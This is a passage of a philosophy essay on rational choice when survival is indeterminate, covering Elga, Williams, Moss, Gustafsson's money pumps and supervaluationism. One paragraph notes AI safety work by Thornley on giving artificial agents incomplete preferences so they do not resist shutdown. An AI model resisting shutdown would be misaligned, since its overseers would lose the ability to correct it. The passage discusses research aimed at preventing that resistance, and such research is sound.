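On every sharpening, investing now leaves Alpha worse off by 1 than waiting and then investing, and rejecting now leaves him worse off by 1 than waiting and then rejecting. Both are sure losses, though small ones. In one respect this is worse for Caprice than the buyback, because there it merely permitted a sure loss, and here it gives Alpha no way to avoid one. Its verdict also conflicts with the rule for whole series of choices. That rule tells Alpha to wait, because if he is Omega the best series is to wait and then invest, and if he is not, it is to wait and then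 reject. Williams accepts that a theory cannot require a good series and forbid its first step.

The trouble arises because Alpha does not always choose the same way. Someone who always rejects, or always invests, would take the money because he knows what he will do in five minutes. Turning down money to wait makes sense only if one expects to choose badly later, and on each sharpening Alpha does expect this. He has an even chance of missing out on a fortune if he is Omega, and an even chance of wasting the party money if he is not.

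### How much would the broker have to pay?

Williams considers only a payment worth 1, but one can derive the general price from his table. Let d be the value of the payment, and k the chance that Alpha will invest after waiting. Then waiting is worth:

If Alpha is Omega: 100k + 10(1 − k) + d = 10 + 90k + d

If Alpha is not Omega: −100k − 90(1 − k) + d = −90 − 10k + d

On the sharpenings where he survives, the alternative is to invest now for +100, so waiting is at least as good only if d is at least 90(1 − k). On the others, he could reject now for −90, so d must be at least 10k. Caprice needs only one sharpening in favour, and therefore permits waiting when

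d ≥ the smaller of 90(1 − k) and 10k

At even chances the two amounts are 45 and 5, so the payment must be worth at least 5. This minimum is highest, at 9, when k = 0.9 and the two amounts are equal. In the story, a 100-dollar party is worth 10 and a 50-dollar party is worth 5. If other small sums are worth the same per dollar, Alpha must refuse anything under 50 dollars for a five-minute wait at even chances, and he never needs to demand more than 90 dollars, whatever the value of k.

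This calculation takes the later chance as given, but if Alpha keeps a scoreboard, agreeing to wait can change that chance. Suppose the broker pays 60 dollars, worth 6. At even chances, waiting is best only on the sharpenings where Alpha does not survive. By waiting he crosses off all the others, so he is now certain to reject, and his forecast of an even chance was wrong. If he had forecast that he would reject, waiting would have been best on those same sharpenings for any payment, and the forecast would have come true. But a forecast that he would invest would have come true in the same way. Alpha's evidence does not determine which forecast he should make, and if he just picks one, he has in effect decided now what to do later.

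### Deciding now

Williams considers whether Alpha may openly accept payment to postpone the decision. Her options would then include waiting and then investing, worth +101 or −99, and waiting and then rejecting, worth +11 or −89. On every sharpening, one of these is better than both investing now and rejecting now.

A person's present options don't include everything that might happen later. A poor darts player who will be tortured if she misses should not accept a bet merely because "accept and hit the bullseye" is the best thing she could do. Williams suggests that what counts as an option depends on what people can intend. The player cannot intend to hit the bullseye if she knows it is beyond her control, but Alpha can intend to invest in five minutes even though he cannot guarantee that he will.

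Williams thinks this answer may be right for the case as Elga described it but does not extend to similar cases. Suppose that waiting brings no payment, only a chance of a much better offer, which would give Omega millions at the same price to Alpha. The offer will come only if some far-fetched event occurs, such as one involving a special session of the United Nations. With suitable odds and prizes, waiting has the same expected utility as before. Alpha would now need a plan for what to do if the event occurs. To have a plan for every event that might matter, he would need a complete hyperplan.

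As before, Alpha can manage with less by deciding to act as if he will survive. But he would then have settled the question before the wait began. People often put off a decision because they do not want to settle it yet, and this reply does not explain why someone who leaves it open should take the money.

### Following a plan one step at a time

Alpha could instead use hyperplans as a guide without adopting one. Each sharpening has a best hyperplan, and Williams proposes that an act is permissible if it is the next step in the best hyperplan for some live sharpening. All of these hyperplans begin with waiting, so Alpha must wait. After the five minutes, they diverge, and he may follow any of them. He collects his dollars and only ever has to consider his current choice.

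Williams thinks one could hold this position, but that it has a significant drawback. We ordinarily explain people's actions by their beliefs, desires and options. Elga's argument against waiting used only these, in the form of expected utilities. If the rational act is instead whatever fits a hyperplan, we can no longer explain in the ordinary way what makes it rational, and merely declaring that Elga's reasoning does not apply is unsatisfying.

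The reply also fits badly with Williams's warning that an adviser should not recommend the first step of a good plan if the agent may go on to ruin it. The scoreboard removes that risk in the buyback, but the risk remains here because every hyperplan includes waiting, so waiting crosses none of them off. An adviser who assumed that Alpha is Omega would therefore know that he had an even chance of rejecting the riches in five minutes. By Williams's standard, the adviser should tell him to invest at once.

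### Calculating as if one will obey

An ordinary-looking decision table can give the same result. To work out what waiting is worth on a given sharpening, Alpha can suppose that he will later do what is best on that sharpening. On the sharpenings where he is Omega, he treats it as certain that he will invest, so waiting is worth 100 + 1 = +101. On the others, he treats it as certain that he will reject, so waiting is worth −90 + 1 = −89. Waiting is then best in both columns.

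The obvious objection is that Alpha does not believe these suppositions. He knows that the chance of each act is one half, and Lewis's Principal Principle is roughly that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it, unless she has further information about the outcome. Williams points out that some established theories of choice also depart from the agent's actual credences, since she weighs the results of an act by how likely they would be on the supposition that she performs it. But she supposes that she performs the very act she is assessing, whereas Alpha would suppose that he will make a particular choice later, and Williams admits that the precedent does little to justify this. He treats the method as a convenient way to find out what the hyperplans recommend. On this view, ordinary reasoning about what to do is mistaken in cases like this and has to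 be adjusted to give the right answers.

### Making up one's mind

Williams's most ambitious reply, mind-making, keeps Elga's description of the choice and the usual way of calculating expected utility, but changes what Alpha believes about his future conduct. Philosophers who analyse a series of choices normally assume that the agent knows she will stay rational throughout. If she thought she might go mad during the five minutes, she would have good reason to refuse the money.

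So far, staying rational has meant following Randomize, which leaves Alpha's later choice open. Williams suggests a stricter meaning. Suppose that, because it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate whether he ought to believe that he is, and therefore what rationality requires him to do. On the sharpenings where he is Omega, rationality requires him to invest. If he is certain that he will be rational, then on those sharpenings he is certain that he will invest, and on the others he is certain that he will reject. The values of waiting are again +101 and −89, but they now come from Alpha's own credences instead of from suppositions he does not believe.

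Neither act is determinately rational on this account. Like the voter with his doubtful promise, Alpha has only "immunity from neutral rational criticism", since nobody can condemn his choice without taking a side on whether he is Omega. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, adds that Alpha is still open to criticism from peers. Someone in his position who made up her mind the other way will think he chose wrongly, and he will think the same of her, whereas people who pick different cupcakes have no such disagreement.

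The assumption that Alpha is rational causes difficulties once he has acted. If he invests, then on the sharpenings where he is not Omega, he must believe that he has just been irrational but will certainly be rational from now on. To avoid this, Williams removes those sharpenings from Alpha's beliefs, and not only from a separate scoreboard. Alpha has made up his mind that he will survive and, like the voter in Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts*, must stick to this judgement.

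This gives Williams an answer to Elga's complaint that Narrow changes a person's beliefs without evidence. Alpha's evidence is that he invested. Investing was rational only on the sharpenings where he is Omega, so if he acts rationally, he is Omega. The woman in the rain-poncho cannot reason like this, because the rational thing for her to wear depends on her evidence about the weather, not on whether it will rain. But the argument relies heavily on the premise that Alpha acts rationally. Had he rejected the offer, the same premise would have led him to conclude that he is not Omega.

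Mind-making also requires Alpha's credences to depart from known chances. He knows that he has an even chance of investing after the wait, yet his credence that he will invest is 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on the rest. Williams replies that Lewis always allowed exceptions for people with information about how a chancy process turns out, and he counts the assumption of rationality as such information. This comparison is strained, because someone who has seen a coin land heads may ignore its earlier even chance of heads, but Alpha has observed no outcome and has only assumed that he will do the right thing.

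It also matters that the belief concerns a physical event. Until now, only Alpha's beliefs about vague matters differed between sharpenings. Now he is certain on every sharpening that he will act rationally, which is a vague claim, and as a result his credence that his hand will sign the contract differs between sharpenings. One attraction of letting Alpha believe that he will survive was that no physical fact could prove him wrong. But in five minutes, his credence about signing will turn out to be badly wrong on some sharpenings.

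### Moss's objections

Moss objects that mind-making makes waiting compulsory. The advantage of waiting is exactly the payment, so one cent is enough to make waiting best on every sharpening. Williams wanted this result, since he considers it obvious that Alpha should take the money. It is less obvious if Alpha feels inclined to invest now but knows that in five minutes he is as likely as not to refuse. He might reasonably think a cent too little for the risk of passing up a fortune.

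The broker may not have to pay. With no payment, waiting is worth +100 or −90, which equals the best alternative in each column. Waiting is therefore determinately rational, while investing now and rejecting now are each rational only on some sharpenings. Williams (2016) argues that the preference for a determinately right act, as with the bower bird's spoon, also leads a moral agent to put off arbitrary judgements until circumstances force her to make one. If the same holds for a selfish agent like Alpha, he should wait even without payment.

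Moss also complains that such an agent ignores evidence of her own vacillation. Suppose the broker has tested Alpha a hundred times, wiping his memory after each trial, and now shows him records that he invested in 50 trials and refused in the other 50. On every sharpening, half of those choices were irrational, but he must still be certain that his next choice will be rational. He cannot avoid the conflict by assuming that he was also rational in the past. Each trial would then rule out the sharpenings on which his choice was irrational, and together the trials would rule out every sharpening.

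Williams's account of such decisions strengthens this objection. Like the voter, Alpha must afterwards regard the process behind his choice as unreliable, and Williams adds that people who think they formed a belief unreliably will keep being tempted to reopen the question. Yet while Alpha waits, he is certain on every sharpening that this same process will produce the right choice. Normally, a person can be certain that an unreliable process will succeed on a particular occasion only if she has special evidence about that occasion.

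Moss's remaining objection is that mind-making commits the agent to betting at any odds on what she will do. Suppose that during the wait the broker offers Alpha two tickets at 99 cents each. One pays a dollar if he invests, the other if he refuses, and he may buy at most one. On the sharpenings where he is certain to invest, the first ticket brings a sure profit of a cent, and on the rest the second ticket does. Buying neither is not best on any sharpening, so Caprice requires him to buy one. Yet he knows that each event has a chance of one half, which would normally make a ticket worth 50 cents.

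Williams has a partial defence, because Alpha tends to win the bets he buys. If Alpha buys the first ticket, he rules out the sharpenings on which it was a bad buy, which are those on which he does not survive. He will therefore invest and win his dollar. But this defence works only if nothing disturbs his new belief. If the broker sells him the ticket and then wipes his memory of it, he chooses afresh and wins only half the time. If he still assumes that he will be rational, he must buy a ticket even when he knows his memory will be wiped, and he then loses 49 cents on average.

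### A weaker assumption

One could weaken mind-making so that Alpha is only fairly confident of his own rationality. Suppose that on each sharpening, his credence that he will later act as it recommends is some high number t. Then:

If Alpha is Omega: waiting is worth 100t + 10(1 − t) + d

If Alpha is not Omega: waiting is worth −90t − 100(1 − t) + d

On the sharpenings where Alpha survives, waiting is at least as good as acting now if d is at least 90(1 − t), and on the others if d is at least 10(1 − t). With t = 0.95, the thresholds are 4.5 and 0.5. At the earlier rate of ten dollars to one unit of utility, Alpha may wait for as little as 5 dollars and has to wait only if the broker pays more than 45 dollars. The weaker assumption therefore partly answers the complaint that waiting becomes compulsory. It also rules out his paying more than 95 cents for a ticket on his own choice.

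But the original puzzle returns for smaller payments. If the broker offers 4 dollars, Caprice again forbids Alpha to wait, although waiting and then investing is still better on every sharpening than investing now. Every positive payment would be enough only if Alpha were certain. A credence of 0.95 is also hard to justify. Philosophers usually assume full rationality when they analyse series of choices, and a credence of one half would match the known chance, but neither reason supports 0.95. With that credence, Alpha would also still be disregarding most of what he knows about his own behaviour. If he took full account of that evidence, his credence in investing would return to one half on every sharpening, and the values would again be +56 and −94.

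### Letting a coin decide

In a last variation, Williams replaces the wait with a coin. Alpha can invest, reject, or take a few dollars and let a fair coin decide between the two. The coin gives the same chances of the same outcomes as waiting and then choosing at random, so on a direct calculation its value is again +56 or −94. Alpha now has no later choice to plan, follow a hyperplan towards, or be certain of making rationally, so none of the four replies changes the figures, and under the theory he may not use the coin.

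If the broker offers only the wait and the coin, Alpha must wait, even without payment. At even chances, Alpha has to refuse 49 dollars to let a coin decide, but on the mind-making account he must accept one cent to wait five minutes and then choose with the same odds. Williams finds this preference for making one's own decisions "both intriguing and puzzling", but he sees no argument that it is mistaken and counts it as a strong prediction of his theory.

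He defends the distinction by considering what might happen next. If Alpha himself chooses to invest, the scoreboard stops him from accepting a later buyback. If the coin makes him invest, he has not taken a side, so he has no reason to cross off one set of sharpenings rather than the other. He may then accept the buyback and suffer the sure loss. With a fair coin and survival on half the sharpenings, this would happen a quarter of the time.

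This is a good reason to avoid the coin when a buyback may follow, but the theory forbids using it even when Alpha knows that the broker will make no more offers. She could also protect herself by resolving to treat the result of the toss as her own decision. In his 2016 paper, Williams appeals instead to moral cases with high stakes, where he thinks it would seem callous to flip a coin. In one of them, Alpha must decide whether Omega or a third person, Beta, will do forced labour, and Omega's labour would be twice as hard as Beta's and last twice as long. Many people would be shocked to see Alpha flip a coin, perhaps because they expect her to look for a reason to choose one of them. But on Williams's theory, she already knows that no reason will settle the matter, and her own judgement would be as arbitrary as the coin.

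## Is it irrational to end up with a sure loss?

The scoreboard, Forward Looking and mind-making each protect Alpha from some sure losses, but each has a drawback. He could instead go on choosing afresh and accept the losses. Whether that would be irrational depends on whether the objection is that he can lose money, that he is bound to lose it, or that he sees the loss coming and takes it anyway. If he applies Caprice separately to each choice, he can lose in the buyback, though he is also free to keep the contract and avoid the loss. When the broker offers him a little money to wait, he is bound to end up slightly worse off than he could have been, because Caprice forbids waiting. When he cancels a contract that he remembers signing, he knows exactly what he is giving up.

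### An agent with no excuse

Elga's case against refusing both bets depends on the agent having no excuse for doing so. She knows that she will be offered both, and Elga stipulates that she will not change her mind about how to interpret or respond to her evidence.

Another argument uses Williams's assumption that a series of good choices is always a good series. If that is true, and investing and then cancelling is a bad series, then at least one of the two choices was bad. A theory that permits both is therefore wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody can say which.

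Ruth Chang reached a similar conclusion by starting from conflicts between values. Williams illustrates Chang's view with the example of someone who owes money to an acquaintance when an urgent need arises in her home village, and who cannot both repay the debt and help. If a credit card company offered to add half a per cent to her donation, she would be as torn as before. The two options are therefore not exactly tied, because a small bonus for one of them would break a tie. Chang describes such options as "on a par".

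This resistance to small bonuses need not be a problem in a single choice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses arguments that use this resistance to show that some options cannot be fully ranked. It concludes that these arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and suggests that there is an obstacle only if the ranking is complete after all.

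Chang noticed a problem that arises over a series of choices. Suppose that A+ is better than A, and that B is on a par with both. Someone who may choose either of two options on a par can choose B over A+ and later choose A over B, which leaves her with A when she could have had A+. Chang concludes that a person's other choices must limit what she may choose now. The buyback has the same structure, with the good party as A+, the contract as B and the mediocre party as A. But Chang's example shows only that someone with this freedom can lose, and she need not know about the later choice when she makes the earlier one.

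### One choice or two

Seidenfeld accepted that a rational agent might refuse both of a pair of bets like Elga's. In a remark Elga quotes, he recalled hearing that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1:2. If each bet risks one dollar to win two, taking both guarantees a net gain of one dollar. Anyone with a precise credence in the event will find at least one of the bets worth taking. Seidenfeld could not say whether refusing both was cowardice, but he was "sure that cowards may be rational".

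He and his colleagues distinguished sharply between making a choice all at once, which decision theorists call the normal form of a problem, and making the same choice in stages, which they call the extensive form. In the normal form of Elga's example, the agent picks one of four packages. She should not pick "neither bet", because "both bets" is certain to pay more. In the extensive form, she never has to choose between just those two packages. Once she has refused Bet A, "both bets" is no longer available. She can have Bet B or nothing, and each is better on some of her credences.

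Seidenfeld's theory therefore does not forbid her to refuse the bets one after the other. It also allows cautious rules for choosing among the remaining options, and Elga notes that some of these rules would require her to take at least one bet.

The same distinction explains why cancelling can look reasonable to Alpha, since the good party is gone by then. But the good party was still available when he invested, and if he knew about the buyback, he could see where investing might lead. Seidenfeld's distinction makes it harder to criticise Alpha for cancelling, but leaves open whether he should have invested.

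### Judging each moment separately

Moss defends a rule she calls Liberal, which permits an agent to do whatever is best on some sharpening, regardless of what she has done before. She contrasts it with Williams's dynamic permissibility, on which earlier acts restrict later ones. Liberal fits a more general view called time-slice rationality, on which what is rational for a person now depends only on her present mental states, and being rational over a longer period is just being rational at each moment in it. Brian Hedden also defends this view, partly with puzzles about personal identity.

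Time-slice rationality does not rule out every scoreboard, though. Alpha's memory of investing is one of his present mental states, so a rule that bound him to what he remembers choosing would be compatible with the definition. The rule would also bind a man who falsely remembered investing, and it would release Alpha if he forgot. To reject the rule, Moss must also claim that such a memory gives Alpha no reason to keep the contract, a claim close to Separability.

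Moss supports her view with examples. In one, a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre is torn between joining the Free French forces and staying to support his mother. In Moss's version, he is already on a train when he reconsiders. If he goes home, he will have wasted the fare and would have been better off never leaving. Yet it would be harsh to call him irrational, because his reasons did not settle the choice before and still do not settle it.

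Another of her examples involves a wildfire. In a case like this, a woman might have time to save either her family photographs or her father's paintings. She starts to load the photographs, then changes her mind and has time to save only some of the paintings. She could have saved all the paintings, but most people would sympathise with her rather than accuse her of a mistake in reasoning.

Moss also points out that we may break ties differently on different days, as when someone who likes two cakes equally chooses one today and the other tomorrow. But this comparison does not help Alpha much, because exact ties do not lead to sure losses. She might swap one cake for the other, but she would not pay a cent to swap back, since a cent is enough to break the tie. Alpha will give up fifty dollars by investing and then cancelling, because a sum that size does not settle his choice either way.

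The student and the woman in the fire are better comparisons, since they do lose something by changing their minds. The fire also shows that a quick change of mind can be excusable. But neither expected to reconsider. Suppose the student had known before he left that a guard would soon offer him half his fare to go home, and that he was as likely as not to accept. If he then buys the ticket and takes the offer a minute later, without thinking again about his mother or the war, he looks much more like Elga's agent.

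Moss's own answer for such cases depends on whether the agent has changed her mind. On her account, a person with imprecise credences acts on a precise credence she identifies with at the time. Someone who refuses Bet A because she considers rain likely, and still considers it likely a moment later, has to accept Bet B. She may refuse it only if she now identifies with a lower credence in rain. Moss's answer is compatible with time-slice rationality, because the credence the agent identifies with is part of her present state of mind. It also gives Moss and Elga some common ground, since his agent is not supposed to change her mind about how to respond to her evidence.

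This seems to me the right criticism of most people who would lose money in the buyback. If Alpha invests as a survivor and cancels a minute later without reconsidering, he has acted on two incompatible views at nearly the same time. But if he has really come to see himself as someone whose life is about to end, the only remaining objection is that he lost fifty dollars. Under mind-making, he could not permissibly switch, but Moss would allow it, even if Alpha knew beforehand that he might.

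### What a money pump assumes

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. Philosophers use such cases to argue that certain kinds of preferences, including incomplete ones, are irrational. A person's preferences are incomplete if she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap. He assumes that a gap, unlike indifference, can remain when either option is made slightly worse.

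The simplest money pump he considers has the same structure as the buyback. Suppose that Alpha has a preferential gap between the party and the contract, and that he knows both offers are coming. Gustafsson argues that he should not invest:

1. Investing and then cancelling is an irrational series of choices.
2. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational series must contain an irrational choice.
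3. Cancelling is not irrational, because Alpha has no preference between the two remaining options, and the good party is a sunk cost.
4. Investing is therefore irrational if he goes on to cancel.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so investing is irrational even if he would keep the contract.

The third step relies on Separability, which anyone who accepts the scoreboard will reject. Moss could question the first step, since on her view a person who is rational at each moment has done nothing wrong. Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects the second step. In his example, which Gustafsson discusses, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts B above A and A above a slightly worse version of A, while the other puts both versions of A above B. Alpha's three courses of action have the same two rankings, one on the sharpenings where he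 is Omega and the other on those where he is not. Each trade follows one of the rankings, but making both trades is wrong on either ranking. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on the series alone would be useless in practice, because it would never guide the agent away from completing the series.

Even if Gustafsson's argument works for incomplete preferences, it does not apply directly to Alpha. A person with a preferential gap prefers neither the contract nor the party, whereas Alpha prefers one of them on every sharpening, but it is indeterminate which. As on Roberts's account, the mistake is cancelling if he is Omega and investing if he is not. Gustafsson's third step therefore fails on some sharpenings, and the argument does not show that Alpha must reject the investment. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), an earlier paper by Gustafsson, contrasts the same two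 interpretations of a hard choice between careers in law and music. He argues there that the difference is crucial to a money pump against intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

### Can the broker force a loss?

In the buyback, Alpha can always refuse to go along with the broker. Gustafsson calls such a money pump non-forcing, and he also constructs a forcing one, in which an agent with incomplete preferences is rationally required to pay. To adapt it to the Cabinet, suppose that the broker makes Alpha up to four offers, stops as soon as he accepts one, and tells him all this in advance. As before, ten dollars are worth 1 to Alpha:

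| Offer | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 10 dollars to be left alone | +9 | −91 |
| 2. Pay 20 dollars to be left alone | +8 | −92 |
| 3. Invest on the usual terms | +100 | −100 |
| 4. Invest for 10 dollars more | +99 | −101 |
| Refuse everything | +10 | −90 |

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the fourth offer, using a precautionary principle. Roughly, an agent should not go on if doing so could turn out worse than stopping and could not turn out better. At the fourth offer, an agent with incomplete preferences might either invest or refuse. At the third, she should invest, because refusing could lead to worse terms and could not lead to anything she prefers. At the second, she might therefore pay 20 dollars, or go on and invest. At the first, she should pay 10 dollars, because going on could cost her 20 and could not lead to anything she prefers. She is therefore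 bound to lose money, although she could have kept all of it by refusing every offer.

One may doubt the principle because she is free to refuse all four offers. Gustafsson answers that once she has refused the third offer, it would not be irrational for her to accept the fourth, so she seems to have no reason to rely on her later self to refuse it.

Under Caprice, the argument breaks down at the third offer. If Alpha is not Omega, going on could lead to something better, because he could keep his money for the party. At even chances of accepting the fourth offer, going on is worth −95.50 on those sharpenings, while investing is worth −100. Caprice therefore allows him to refuse the third offer. The values of going on after each refusal, if he always chooses afresh and survives on half the sharpenings, are as follows:

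| After refusing | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 3 | +54.50 | −95.50 |
| Offer 2 | +77.25 | −97.75 |
| Offer 1 | +42.63 | −94.88 |

At every offer, accepting is best on half the sharpenings and refusing is best on the other half. He is therefore never required to pay, so Gustafsson's result does not apply here.

But the broker hardly needs it. Under Randomize without a scoreboard, Alpha pays 10 dollars half the time and 20 dollars a quarter of the time, and he invests on the worse terms one time in sixteen. Each of these is a sure loss, so his chance of suffering one is 13/16. When he pays 10 dollars at the start, he knows that he is taking a sure loss and that he could keep the money by refusing everything, but he does not trust himself to do so. Given what he knows about his later choices, paying is sensible if he is not Omega, just as a gambler might sensibly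 pay a friend to keep him out of the casino. It is odd to call this payment irrational in itself, but the way of choosing that made it worthwhile needs defending.

Mind-making would save him the money. If he is certain that he will choose rationally later, continuing after the first offer is worth +100 or −90, which is better than paying in both columns. He would then either invest on the usual terms or keep his 100 dollars.

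### Losing money and missing a gain

Gustafsson objects only to preferences that lead people to pay for what they could have kept for free. He does not think passing up a certain benefit is always a sign of irrationality. Suppose someone can accept an endless series of offers, each of which adds to her money, but she must return everything and pay a penalty if she accepts them all. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so she must pass up a certain gain however sensible her preferences are.

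By this standard, Alpha's loss in the buyback is worse than the missed gain when Elga's agent refuses both bets. But the endless series is a weak excuse for Elga's agent, because she could easily have had the five dollars by taking both bets.

Gustafsson also denies that it matters how likely anyone is to meet such a broker. He considers preferences irrational everywhere if there is some possible situation in which they would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality. On this view, the remedy for incomplete preferences is to complete them. He adds that a person need not rank every pair of options in advance, as long as she is disposed to rank them if she compares them. Alpha could adopt a ranking too, but he would know that it was right on some sharpenings and wrong on others.

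### Refusing to go backwards

Some of the recent debate about money pumps comes from AI safety research. Elliott Thornley proposed giving artificial agents incomplete preferences so they would not resist being shut down, and critics argued that such agents would choose strategies that are worse in every case than some alternative. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions about how agents choose. An agent can avoid a sure loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

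This policy would protect Alpha in the buyback. By investing, he turns down the chance to keep his 100 dollars, so he may not then sell the investment back for less. The policy is also less restrictive than the scoreboard. If the broker offers to return all 100 dollars, Alpha may accept, since he would be no worse off than if he had never invested. The scoreboard would forbid this. If the broker offers the loan and then the investment, the policy lets Alpha take both and gain five dollars for certain, provided that turning down the loan counts as turning down every package that includes it. The scoreboard always limits him to one of the two. Preventing a sure loss therefore requires much less consistency than Williams asks for.

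A simpler policy, which needs no memory, is to trade only for something one prefers. It also keeps Alpha out of the buyback, since he does not determinately prefer the contract to his party. But suppose he starts with the mediocre party and can swap it for the contract, then the contract for the good party. Under this policy, he will refuse the first swap and miss a certain improvement.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved that agents with incomplete preferences need not choose strategies that are worse than others in every case. Some critics answer that an agent who commits to a plan, or keeps to her earlier choices, behaves from then on as if her preferences were complete. In a reply to one of them, Petersen argues that repeated choice does not reduce the options an agent may choose if she knows which situations she might face, even if she is uncertain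 which will arise. If she has overlooked some possibilities, the reduction is limited. He adds that we can make sense of incomplete preferences even in a single choice.

Alpha could adopt Thornley's policy without settling whether he will survive. But the policy violates Separability, as the scoreboard does, because it makes his choice depend on an option he turned down and can no longer take.

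## Would a different view of indeterminacy, or of what matters in survival, prevent the loss?

Alpha can lose money in the buyback because he refuses to weigh one column of the broker's table against the other. If he instead gives a weight of k to the column where he is Omega and 1 − k to the other, the calculations are the same as for the machine that runs on chance. He invests if k is above 0.1 and, having invested, refuses the buyback if k is above 0.05, so no fixed weight leads him to invest and then cancel. If k is between 0.05 and 0.1, he turns the investment down but would keep the contract if someone gave it to him.

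This protects Alpha without requiring him to keep track of his past choices. When he considers cancelling, he needs to know only k and what can still happen, so he respects Separability, and the man who received the same contract as a gift would give the broker the same answer. This also removes the puzzle about waiting. If k is above 0.1, Alpha knows that he will still want to invest in five minutes, so he can take the broker's dollars and wait.

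But the Cabinet involves no chances, so k has to measure something else. It could be Alpha's confidence in a fact nobody can discover, or the degree to which it is true that he survives. If Parfit is right that identity is not what matters, k could be the share of his ordinary self-concern that Alpha should extend to Omega.

### A hidden fact

On the epistemicist view, one column of the table is correct, but Alpha does not know which. His k is then an ordinary credence, and he can maximize expected utility as he would when uncertain about any other fact.

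List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, show what leads to this view. They treat the sharpenings as voters whose verdicts must yield one overall verdict on each claim. Suppose that the method for combining them must meet four conditions:

1. It works whatever the sharpenings say, as long as each of them obeys classical logic.
2. The overall verdict also obeys classical logic and makes every claim either true or false.
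3. If the sharpenings agree about everything, the overall verdict is the one they agree on.
4. The verdict on a claim depends only on what the sharpenings say about that claim.

The only methods that meet all four conditions use a single sharpening to decide every question. The theorem does not identify this "dictatorial" sharpening, and epistemicists say we cannot identify it.

Letting the majority of sharpenings decide would break the second condition, because two claims can each be true on most sharpenings while their conjunction is false on most. List and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by giving up the fourth condition. The majority decides certain basic claims, and logic settles the rest. If "Alpha is Omega" were a basic claim, Alpha would survive whenever it was true on more than half of the sharpenings. He could then ignore one column of the table and would be safe from the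 broker. But survival would have a sharp boundary, and the Cabinet's operator could produce an indeterminate case only by arranging an exact tie. List and colleagues mention such methods without defending them as accounts of truth.

Epistemicism therefore implies that there is a fact about whether Alpha survives that he could not discover even if he knew where every particle of Omega's body would be. Many philosophers find that hard to believe. Epistemicism also raises a difficulty about k. With the chance machine, a credence of one half matches how often people survive. But if a hundred exact duplicates of Alpha went through the Cabinet with the dials in the same position, epistemicism implies that either all or none would survive, and nobody could tell which. So no record of past cases could support a credence of one half. Alpha could treat all the sharpenings as equally likely to be the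 correct one, but he has no evidence that they are.

If Alpha's evidence does not support an exact credence, he may have an imprecise one, and then the sure loss can return. Suppose his credence that he survives ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The original broker cannot hurt him, since every number in that range is above 0.1. But another broker could sell him a contract worth 10 units to him if he is Omega, for 70 dollars (7 units), and then offer to buy it back for 30 dollars (3 units). Caprice permits him to buy the contract, because it is worth 8 units at a credence of 0.8, and to sell it back, because it is worth only 2 at a credence of 0.2. If he does both, he loses 40 dollars whether or not he is Omega. A hidden fact therefore protects him fully only if he also has a precise credence about it, as Elga thinks he should.

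Andrew Bacon's book *Vagueness and Thought* (2018) gives a strict account of what fixes k. Bacon accepts classical logic and holds that rational people who know all the precise facts must have the same credence in any vague claim. If one duplicate of Alpha had a credence of 0.3 in surviving and another had 0.6, at least one would be irrational or confused about what survival is. This gives Alpha an exact number to aim at, but it is hard to believe that merely understanding the word "survive" commits everyone to the same number.

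### Truth by degrees

An alternative is to say that there is no hidden fact and that "Alpha is Omega" is partly true. In his paper on nonclassical minds, Williams argues that a theory like this is incomplete until it says what to believe about an indeterminate claim. His test is to ask how confident God would be in the claim, given that God knows everything. Four theories that use exactly the same sharpenings give different answers. Suppose that Alpha is Omega on 60 per cent of them:

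| What it takes for a claim to be true | God's credence that Alpha survives | What Alpha should do about the investment |
|---|---|---|
| It is true on every sharpening | 0 | Reject |
| It is true on at least one sharpening | 1 | Invest |
| Truth comes in degrees, equal to the share of sharpenings | 0.6 | Invest (+20 against −30) |
| It is true on the correct sharpening, but it is indeterminate which that is | Indeterminate whether 0 or 1 | Indeterminate |

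The third column applies these credences to the broker's offer. The first three theories each give Alpha a fixed credence, so he cannot be led to invest and then cancel. But however the operator sets the dials, the first theory has him ignore Omega's welfare and the second has him treat Omega as himself. Williams's elimination argument was meant to exclude these two constant policies. Only the fourth theory assigns no weights to the columns, and Williams finds it the most natural one to combine with Caprice and Randomize. The sure loss is therefore a problem for one way of understanding sharpenings, and a supervaluationist can avoid it by choosing another.

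The degree theory is the most attractive of the three that avoid the loss, because Alpha's concern then varies with how close he is to surviving. However, the usual theory of belief no longer applies as it stands. It assumes that someone who knew everything would be certain of each claim or of its negation, but on the degree theory such a person would be 60 per cent confident that Alpha survives. Logic also has to change, or at least the definition of validity does, since a valid argument is now one whose conclusion is never less true than its premises allow.

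Williams shows that much of the old theory can be rebuilt. A person's credence in a claim should be the average of the degrees of truth it might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If Alpha thinks it equally likely that the operator has set the dials for 0.4 or for 0.8, his credence should be 0.6. According to the ordinary Dutch book argument, a person whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The mathematician Jeff Paris adapted this argument to theories that use degrees of truth. So an agent who sets her credences by averaging degrees of truth has much the same protection against sure loss as one whose credences follow the ordinary rules of probability.

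Still, accepting degrees of truth does not settle how they should guide desire. Dorothy Edgington works with degrees that have the same structure, but she would not use them in this way. Her example is a "pepple", a fruit halfway between an apple and a pear. On the degree theory in the table, how much someone would like a pepple affects how much she wants an apple, in proportion to how far a pepple counts as an apple. On Edgington's view the two desires are independent. Some theories also use degrees that need not sum to one, so they do not always supply weights that do. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) let a state of the world belong to the set of possibilities to such a degree, between 0 and 1. They do not intend these degrees to replace probabilities.

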